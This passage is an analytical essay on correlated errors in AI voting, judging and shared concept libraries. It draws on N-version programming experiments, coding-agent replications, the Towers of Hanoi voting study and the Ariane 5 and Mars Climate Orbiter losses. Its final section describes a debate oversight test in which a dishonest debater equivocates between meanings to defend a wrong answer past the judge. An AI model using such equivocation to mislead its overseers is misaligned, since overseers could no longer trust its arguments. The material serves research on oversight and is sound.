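Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for language models that judge which of two responses is better. Their main group of ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21, so it was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A group of three stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and was equivalent to only 1.41. These three were right 91–93% of the time, but they tended to be wrong together, even though they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate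 models agree more often on their mistakes. None of these models consulted a shared library, so calls to them would have errors in common even before a faulty library entry added more.

Such correlations limit what voting can achieve. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates that, over most of the range of correlations measured between different models, an infinitely large majority vote would still keep 21% to 90% of the errors of a single agent that is right 80% of the time. (The drug review keeps 53%.) A vote can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option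 87% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number measures information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be. When they combined six strong judges with five weaker ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while the vote of the three strong judges from different companies was right 93.3% of the time, with an effective number of only 1.41. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how joint failures vary from one input to another.

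### When readers split over a meaning

The faulty entry considered so far misleads nearly everyone who uses it, but an ambiguous entry misleads only some readers, so the result of a majority vote depends on whether most of them are misled. The table gives the chance that the vote goes wrong, assuming that each reader picks a sense independently and that the wrong sense leads to the wrong answer.

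| Readers who take the wrong sense | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |

A large enough majority vote removes the error if fewer than half of the readers take the wrong sense, but makes it almost certain if more than half do. In the second case, *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) puts the chance that a majority of n voters is right at no more than exp(−2n(q − ½)²), where q is the share of readers who take the wrong sense. With 1,001 voters and q = 0.6, that is about two in a billion. An overseer who sees only the result can't tell a successful vote from a failed one, since both look decisive.

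Two libraries with the same correlation can therefore have very different failure rates under a vote. In the drug review, 1% of entries are faulty and mislead 90% of the calls that use them. Suppose that in another library about 4.4% of entries are ambiguous, 43% of the calls that use them misread them, and calls make no other mistakes. A single call errs 1.89% of the time in both libraries, and ρ is 0.42 in both, so the effective number of voters is also the same. A vote of 1,001 calls fails 1% of the time in the first library but less than once in a million in the second, where the misreaders are almost always a minority. This benefit depends on a large vote, since a vote of three in the second library still fails about 1.7% of the time.

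When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority. If 40% of readers understand the entry correctly and the rest split equally between two wrong senses, the correct answer still comes first, as long as the wrong senses lead to different answers. On a yes-or-no question, both wrong senses may well lead to the same wrong answer, which then wins by 60 to 40.

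The assumption that readers choose independently is also doubtful. Copies of one model will probably tend to interpret an ambiguous entry in the same sense. A second call then adds little, and the entry behaves much like a sound or a wrong one, depending on which sense they choose.

### The same average in larger pieces

A shared fault does not necessarily raise the average error rate. Suppose a review consists of 1,000 checks and can be run in two ways. In the first, every call writes its own definition, which has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. In the second, all the calls use one entry with the same 1% chance of being faulty. Either way, the average error rate is 1.89%, or about 19 wrong answers per review.

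With separate definitions, nearly every review has between 6 and 32 wrong answers. With a shared entry, 99 reviews in 100 have about 10, and the remaining one has about 900. A typical review has fewer wrong answers with the shared library, so anyone who judges the library by typical reviews will be too optimistic. An auditor who examined 20 reviews that used shared entries, each entry written separately from the others, would have an 82% chance of seeing no review with about 900 wrong answers, and might conclude that sharing had halved the errors.

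Whether concentrating the errors does harm depends on how many errors the task can tolerate. Some calculations, like the multiplication tree, fail if any step is wrong. With 50 steps, such a calculation succeeds 39% of the time with separate definitions and 60% of the time with a shared entry, because sharing concentrates the errors in fewer calculations, and a single error is enough to make each one fail. If the 1,000-check review could tolerate up to 50 wrong answers, the shared entry would be worse. The review would exceed that limit one time in a hundred, by about 850 answers, while with separate definitions it would practically never exceed it.

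## Experiments on separate reasoners given one specification

The error rates in the drug review are invented. Researchers have measured shared errors by giving many people or models the same task, keeping them apart, and counting how often they failed on the same inputs. The earliest of these experiments were on N-version programming, the method behind the voting programs that Eckhardt and Lee modelled. The shared specification works like a small concept library, since every team looks up the same definitions and none can change them.

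### Twenty-seven programs

In the best-known test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia write nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, write 18. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the task with one another. Each program had to decide from up to 100 simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. It based its decision on 15 conditions, such as whether any three consecutive points were too spread out to fit in a circle of a given radius.

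The specification ended with a glossary that defined terms such as "angle" and "radius". It also required the programmers to compare real numbers only through a supplied function, which used the first six significant digits, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures. An earlier experiment at another institute had exposed ambiguities in the problem, and Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove them. They accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests.

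They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 true-or-false results with those of a 28th, "gold" program. They estimated that these inputs covered about twenty years of unusual radar events. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given the individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs.

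Knight and Leveson measured the gap with the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where n is the number of tests, K is the number on which at least two programs failed, and P is the probability of such a test under independence. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. They got 100.51.

Shared teachers do not explain this. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would have had less than one failure in common on average.

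### Shared faults and coinciding ones

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near 180 degrees. Angles of 3.14109 and 3.14129 radians differ in the fifth digit, while their cosines are both −1.00000 to six digits. The supplied comparison function, meant to prevent false alarms, therefore helped make an otherwise reasonable shortcut a fault in all four programs.

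Experience did little to prevent shared faults. The programmer with the most experience in real-time systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with other participants' programs. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later analysis of the same programs, found that programs could also fail together because of apparently different errors. Some special cases in the input cause difficulty in several parts of the solution, so programmers can make mistakes in different parts and their programs still fail on the same inputs. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's idea that some inputs are harder than others. An overseer who finds two calls making different mistakes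 therefore can't conclude that they will go wrong on different questions.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They said that the experiment measured casual classroom programming, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In their own study, which used programs in six languages, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

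Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed together. A group led by NASA ran that test on 20 programs from four universities, whose programmers had followed a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group.

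The two sides also disagreed about the specification. The UCLA document ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, whereas Knight and Leveson's described only what the program had to do. Knight and Leveson argued that the longer document left less room for diversity, and Avizienis's own report conceded that part of it was overspecified. People writing a concept library also have to choose how much to prescribe. A detailed procedure gives each call fewer chances to make its own mistakes, but if the procedure is wrong, every call that follows it will be wrong too.

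Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only when most of the programs make similar errors, because otherwise there is no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is clearly right for an aircraft, but a drug review could tolerate some missing answers because it can send a split vote to a person.

The critics were right about scale. The programs were a few hundred lines long, students wrote them, and nobody should assume the factor of ten holds for other problems. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for this problem, and the evidence supported that claim.

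They had never said that voting was useless, and their reply reports that it helped a good deal. Voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to 40. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million. A large enough vote would have removed the failures, because no input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail.

### Forty years later, with coding agents

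Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and run code. They gave the original specification, word for word, to five systems running a total of 23 models, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. The table compares these programs with the students', each run on a million inputs. The expected figures for votes of three and the expected figure for joint failures in 1986 follow from the published failure counts.

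| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | 0.3 |

Voting cut the students' failures about seventeenfold but the agents' only threefold, even though the agents looked closer to independence when judged by joint failures. They had about four times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students. The count of joint failures misses the difference in voting because it treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which eighteen fail. The agents' expected number is also misleadingly high, since about three-quarters of it comes from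 one very bad program that failed 10,469 times.

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. Their counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In any group that contains two of those 18, the faulty pair outvotes the third program on all 419, however good that program is. There are 5,406 such groups. Another 46 contain a different pair of programs, which have ten failures in common, and the remaining 11,844 groups never failed. That gives the average:

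(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 ≈ 131

No group failed more than 419 times, so voting protected against the very bad program, but it did little about the shared fault. An average single program failed 387 times, 157 of them on those 419 inputs and 230 on all other inputs. After a vote of three, 131 of the 157 failures remained and almost none of the 230. Voting had the same effect in the drug review, where it removed the slips but left the faulty entry's errors.

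Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so a majority vote of all 48 would have been correct on every input. Using only programs from OpenAI's Codex would also have worked, because none of its 11 accepted programs failed.

### A shared misconception and a misleading glossary

The 419 shared failures come from a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program has to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, the circumcircle can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 1 encloses (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 5.05. A program that relies on the circumcircle will wrongly report that these points don't fit in a circle of radius 2.

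Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems to put too much blame on the specification in this case, because the condition is whether a circle can contain the points, with no requirement that it pass through them. The misconception came from the models. A single library entry with a correct method for finding the smallest enclosing circle might well have prevented the failure in all 18 programs.

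The specification did have a fault elsewhere. Two other conditions test whether an angle is less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where ε is an input. The glossary says that an angle can be measured clockwise or counterclockwise and that "either can be used in this problem". This is true in exact arithmetic, because an angle a is below the lower limit exactly when 2π − a is above the upper one. But the specification also requires the six-digit comparison function, and six significant digits are coarser for a large number than for a small one, so the two measurements can give different results.

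Suppose ε is 3 and the angle between the points is 0.141591 radians. This is below the lower limit of 0.141593, so the condition holds. Measured the other way round, the angle and the upper limit are both 6.14159 to six digits, so the function treats them as equal and the condition fails. Some programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the larger angle, which the glossary allowed, and Ron and colleagues recorded failures because their reference program used the smaller one.

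Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults in their programs involved ambiguity, inconsistency or deficiency in the specification, although later accounts sometimes blame ambiguity for the 1986 result too. Their view is compatible with the 2026 finding, since the misleading sentence in the glossary may not have caused any of the faults they examined. Still, the sentence got past a careful rewrite and 27 programmers. The glossary entry and the comparison function each look sensible on their own, so a reviewer who checked one entry at a time would probably have missed the problem.

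Both experiments scored each program against a reference program written from the same specification, so they could not detect errors in the specification itself. If it had described the wrong missile defence system, every program could have implemented it perfectly and the experiments would have recorded no failures. They therefore measure the errors readers make when working from a mostly sound text. In a concept library, a faulty entry would add to those errors.

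### Different vendors, languages and prompts

If copies of one model share too many errors, mixing different models is an obvious remedy. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They chose 224 programming-contest problems that were neither trivial nor hopeless for the models, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 72% did.

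They then measured what share of the benefit of voting survived. If independent failures would have raised reliability by ten points and the vote raised it by four, the share is 0.4. For groups of three programs they found:

| What varied | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Mixing models made the most difference, while mixing prompts had very little effect. Groups of five did no better overall than groups of three, but which models were paired mattered a good deal. Groups of five drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, got 0.69 of the possible benefit. No pairing beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time alone.

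Programs that fail on different inputs can still have the same underlying fault. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, which was to work out how values on a grid were connected, they found 16 patterns of failure among 34 programs. Most of these programs made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

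Ron and colleagues also found that pairs of failing programs often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 87 of 158 pairs from different coding agents, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent. It also happened in 81 of 146 pairs written in different programming languages.

Models also tend to make the same errors on questions outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly on one public leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed only slightly more often than the rest. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), pairs of models with the same pre-training lineage agreed on an error 42.0% of the time, and pairs with different lineages 43.9%.

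Mixing models helps only a little with numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between different models. By the formula for effective numbers, 30 answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models are worth about 1.65.

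*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. This probably overstates how much the models share, because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. When something happens that nobody could have foreseen, all three models are wrong in the same direction even if they reasoned independently.

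The studies disagree about whether better models share fewer errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, while *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes. But the first study measured whether programs fail on the same tests, and the second measured whether models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Accurate models may also agree more because their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a very tempting wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, so their result may not hold for the current best ones.

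Shared errors also weaken checking, because a model that grades another will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, for this reason, model judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Vendor names are therefore a poor guide to whether models are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives some likely reasons, including overlapping training data, models derived from a common base, and shared test suites. It recommends measuring the correlation between models directly, and again whenever a model changes. It adds that no mixture of models helps with a fault in the specification, which the models did not write and must take as given.

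### A million steps without an error

One recent experiment seems to be very strong evidence for small steps and voting. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models failed beyond about six disks when they had to produce the whole solution in one call.

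Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate set of calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. A call saw the positions of the disks, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. It returned a move and the new positions, and the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and all the errors agree on one wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

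p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The team used k = 3, and the system solved the puzzle without a mistake. If one call in a thousand is wrong, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion times, and the chance of any error in the whole solution is about one in a thousand. At that error rate, a correct solution would be practically impossible without voting.

This calculation assumes that repeated calls err independently, which was nearly true here. In two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. But some inputs were harder than others. At step 10,241, several calls read the stack on one peg upside down and chose the same wrong move, and the vote took 18 rounds. These calls recorded the resulting stack in two different ways, which helped by splitting their votes between different answers.

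The rule in the prompt made each step much easier by reducing it to a choice between two cases, with no need to plan. If the previous move was not of the smallest disk, the call should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move of another disk. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the rule because they wanted to test how well models execute a plan, not whether they can find one. The rule is a library entry, and more than three million calls relied on it.

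The rule is also correct only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, following it would move the whole stack to the middle peg in about two million legal moves, but the puzzle requires the stack to end on the third peg. Every call that followed the rule would still agree with the others, so the votes would be as decisive as before.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that voting can control slips when the shared rule is right. It does not measure how much the rule contributed, because the team did not run the full puzzle without it or with a faulty version. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the calls themselves proposed and voted on ways to split the problem. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test. This suggests that calls can sometimes find a good procedure without being given one, at least in arithmetic.

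A call might detect a faulty rule, but the system would probably not register the problem. Calls could return only a move and a set of positions, and the system discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text) because long answers usually came from confused reasoning. In one published long answer, the model raised the possibility of a mistake and rechecked the rules. The rules were right, and the model had misread the puzzle. If a rule were faulty, the same filter would tend to discard answers that questioned it with good reason.

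## Correct components reused under changed assumptions: Ariane 5 and Mars Climate Orbiter

The Towers of Hanoi rule led to more than a million correct moves in a row, but with one more disk it would have led to a wrong solution. An entry's long record of success is a poor guide to its next use if the new conditions differ in a way that affects it. Engineers missed such differences before two spacecraft losses in the 1990s, and official investigations later traced both losses in detail.

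### Ariane 5: a number too large for its slot

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in software that engineers had reused from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software ran on the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to work out which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The system sends these figures to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Before lift-off, the system aligns itself by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. This calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless in flight.

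On Ariane 4, the alignment function nevertheless kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, this let the launch team restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. The Board presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well. This is generally sensible, since any change can introduce a mistake.

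The alignment calculation produced a value called the "horizontal bias", which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767, so the conversion fails for any larger value. The developers had found seven variables whose conversion might fail this way. They protected four but not the other three, which included the horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

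It stayed small enough on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The rocket broke up less than three seconds after the first conversion failed:

1. The conversion failed in the backup unit 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, or about 30 seconds after lift-off. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this type, so the backup stopped.
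2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit stopped for the same reason.
3. The main computer had no working backup to switch to. It received a diagnostic pattern from the active unit and treated it as flight data.
4. From this data it calculated that the rocket had swung off course, which had not happened, and it turned the nozzles as far as they would go to correct the error.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. At 39 seconds, air pressure tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

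The alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds after it caused the failure.

### Why the second unit gave no protection

The two units had identical hardware and software and were measuring the same flight, so a value too large for one was too large for both. If the active unit had failed first, the main computer could have switched to the backup, but the backup would have failed a twentieth of a second later. Even ten such units would all have stopped, much as voters all go wrong when they read the same faulty entry.

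The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down the broken unit and use the other. But the error came from code that both units shared, so this response shut down two units whose hardware still worked. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought that the units' computers could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude (the direction it was pointing). The rocket might well have survived if they had, since the failed calculation served no purpose in flight.

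The diagnostic pattern caused a similar problem. It was a useful record of the unit's failure and became dangerous only when the main computer read it as a measurement of the rocket's attitude.

### How correct was the old software?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, call the Ariane 5 accident a "reuse specification error". They argue that the analysis justifying the unprotected conversion was right for Ariane 4, and that the mistake was reusing the software without a precise statement of what it required.

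The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's findings are less flattering to the original developers. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and concluded that nobody had fully understood what values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off. The software worked on Ariane 4, but perhaps partly by luck. Similarly, years of good answers from a library entry show that the conditions it needs have held so far, but somebody still has to work out what those conditions are.

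The people who might have noticed the problem on Ariane 5 lacked at least one of the facts they needed. The project's partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code did not explain why three conversions were left unprotected, and the reasoning was effectively hidden among a large number of other documents. The specification also lacked a "declaration of limitation", a list of restrictions that follow from how the unit was built. The Board said such a declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device and would have helped reveal the mismatch with the new trajectory.

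Engineers could also have found the problem by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals for an Ariane 5 flight, but nobody ran this test. Simulations of complete flights used software models instead of the real units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. The Board accepted the technical arguments for this decision, but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for a new rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

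### Mars Climate Orbiter: a number read in the wrong unit

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter on 11 December 1998 to study Martian weather. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels, which built up momentum because sunlight pressed unevenly on the craft. Short thruster firings removed the momentum, but each one also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, so navigators needed to know the size of every push.

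A program on the ground calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each thruster firing and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so when a firing delivered 4.45 newton-seconds, the program recorded 1, which was correct in pound-force seconds. The navigation software read this as 1 newton-second, about 22% of the actual impulse.

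The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, which made the errors matter more. The spacecraft had a solar array on only one side, so sunlight twisted it more than it had twisted Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter with symmetrical arrays. Engineers had planned to cancel the effect by flipping the spacecraft 180 degrees every day, but they dropped the plan, and the navigators did not hear about the change. Over nine months, the small errors added up to a path about 170 kilometres too low at Mars.

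| Time | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last planned course correction, 15 September 1999 | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before arrival, 23 September | As low as 110 km |
| Estimate after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

NASA considered 80 kilometres the lowest altitude that the spacecraft could survive. It either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through and went back into orbit around the Sun.

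### Warnings that nobody followed up

For the first four months, the navigators could not use the files because of formatting errors, and relied on emailed notices of when the thrusters fired. They began using the corrected files in April 1999. Within a week it was apparent that the files underestimated the effect of the firings.

The cause was hard to see from Earth because the navigators could measure the effect of a firing only along the line of sight, from the Doppler shift of the spacecraft's radio signal, and most of each push was at right angles to that line. However, path estimates based on Doppler data alone consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars than the other estimates did, and nobody resolved the difference. The spacecraft also calculated its own velocity changes, in the correct units, and sent them to Earth. NASA's investigators thought an early comparison of these figures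 with the tracking data might have exposed the error, but the navigators did not learn that the figures existed until long after launch.

The team discussed the discrepancies by email and never filed the formal report that would have obliged someone to resolve them. In a second report, NASA (2000) added that the ground program's developers were inexperienced and that nobody had classed the program as critical to the mission. The navigators were also running two other Mars missions. According to NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), they relied on what they knew of the earlier orbiter, so they too carried over assumptions that no longer held.

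Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the spacecraft's path. They had not prepared or tested the procedure, and the automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time for it. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the unit error was discovered two days later.

### A missing condition and a false one

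In both accidents, someone took code or a number that was right in one setting and used it in another without the information needed to use it correctly. For Ariane 5, the missing information was the range of values the code could handle, and for the orbiter it was the unit of measurement. Investigators study failures, so these cases can't show how often reuse goes wrong. Ariane 4 had flown the same type of inertial reference system without this failure.

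The remedies differ, however. The Ariane 5 engineers needed somebody to state the range clearly. The orbiter's navigators already had a unit stated in the interface specification, but it was wrong for the file they were using. Printing the specification's label, "newton-seconds", beside each number would only have made the file look more trustworthy. The project needed a check that the stated unit was correct, and NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the program end to end against the specification.

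### The definition of "confirmed" with its conditions attached

The outdated version of the drug review's entry resembles the Ariane software, since it relied on a list that librarians had cleared of repeat reports. Someone who knew this could have written the entry as follows:

> Rule: A claim is independently confirmed when two sources with no author in common state it.
>
> Use only if: Both sources are on the review's list, and since the last source was added, librarians have checked the list for repeat reports of the same trial.
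>
> Reason: The rule includes no check for shared data because the librarians have already done one.
>
> Otherwise: Answer "rule does not apply" and say why. Do not answer "confirmed" or "not confirmed".

A call that finds the review article and the textbook chapter now detects that neither is on the list, so it returns "rule does not apply" instead of "confirmed". Its parent can then use another call to trace where the data came from. But if the parent counts every answer except "not confirmed" as support, it makes much the same mistake as Ariane's main computer, which treated a failure report as a measurement.

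The stated reason helps with cases the conditions do not mention, because a reader who knows why the rule ignores shared data can judge whether the rule still makes sense. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board similarly recommended that engineers give the documents justifying their code as much attention as the code itself, and keep the two consistent.

A call also needs enough information to tell whether the conditions hold. Software could check whether a source is on the list, but a call given only its question may not have the date of the librarians' last check. Its parent would have to pass that date down.

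### What the conditions cannot anticipate

People write down the conditions they can imagine failing. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts that Ariane's developers would have recorded a limit on the horizontal bias, because they thought an excessive value improbable. The first writer of the drug review's entry might likewise have left out the librarians' work because every search at the time used their list.

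The longer entry has gaps too. Suppose two trials with different authors and patients send their blood samples to the same laboratory, where a badly calibrated machine misses signs of liver damage. Both reports are on the list and neither repeats the other, so every condition holds, and a call that correctly follows the entry answers "confirmed" even though both findings depend on the same faulty machine. The writer could add a condition about laboratories, and later others about shared funding or software, but each addition takes more of a short call's time and makes the condition that matters easier to overlook. Garlington raises a similar worry about reviewers who must check many written conditions.

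Writers can also get a condition wrong. Jézéquel and Meyer proposed a precondition for the Ariane code, meaning a statement in the code of what must be true before anyone uses it. Garlington points out that their sample takes an integer as its input, although the software failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer. The sample also sets only an upper limit, so it would accept a negative number too large in magnitude to fit.

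Jézéquel and Meyer thought that explicit preconditions would probably have prevented the loss, since any competent review team would have checked them. Garlington's best reply is that a reviewer could not have compared the limit with the new trajectory, because the partners had left the trajectory out of the specification. That seems right, and is a reason to record both the conditions a library entry depends on and the conditions in each new setting. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers do both, by stating every restriction on a unit's use and including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

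## Ambiguous and manipulated definitions

Words can cause the same kind of error as Mars Climate Orbiter's mismatched units. One call may return "independently confirmed" in a different sense from the one used by the call that relies on the answer. Philosophers call this equivocation, the use of one term in two senses within a single argument.

### How two sound steps make an unsound argument

Suppose the drug review's entry reads:

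> A claim is independently confirmed when two separate sources state it.

A checking call finds that the review article and the textbook chapter both state that the drug does not harm the liver. It uses "source" to mean a publication, so it returns "independently confirmed". A call further up the tree, which has to estimate the risk that the review has missed real liver damage, uses "source" to mean a trial, so it treats the finding as confirmed by two separate trials. If a single trial would miss such damage 10% of the time, two separate trials would both miss it 1% of the time, so the call reports a risk of 1%. The correct figure is 10%, because the article and the chapter both rely on the manufacturer's one trial.

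Each call chose a reasonable meaning and reasoned correctly from it. The argument fails because no single meaning makes both steps true:

| Meaning of "source" | Do two sources state the claim? | Do two sources mean two trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Yes | No |
| Trial | No | Yes |

If both calls had used "publications" as the meaning, the second would have detected that it had no count of trials. If both had used "trials", the first would have returned "not confirmed". Either meaning is safe if every call uses it, whereas the wrong entry causes errors even when every call interprets it the same way.

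Voting may not help here. A hundred calls given a list of publications may all take "source" to mean a publication, while a hundred calls given a question about trial statistics may all take it to mean a trial. Both votes are then unanimous, and an overseer has to compare the meanings used in the two steps to find the fault. The reply "confirmed" does not show the difference, but a slightly longer one would, such as "two publications state this, and they may report the same trial".

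### Debaters who change what they meant

A team at OpenAI ran into equivocation while testing debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems defend different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The debaters break their claims into smaller ones and the debate narrows to one of these, so the judge, like a reasoning call, sees only a small part of the argument. In the tests, people took the place of the AI systems, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes how the dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and later claim whichever meaning best suited the part under discussion.

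One of the team's examples uses prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater says there are five, because three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If "between" includes both ends, both smaller claims are true, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes the lower end, nothing is counted twice, but the second claim is false. By switching meanings, a debater can defend each step in turn. The drug review makes a similar mistake when it counts one trial twice.

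In that example, the honest debater can ask what "between" means. The team's physics questions were harder. In one about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg's displacement" could include or exclude the air, and it had several other possible readings. Explaining the difference used up much of the judge's limited attention. Judges couldn't rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because the honest debater also had to use ambiguous words.

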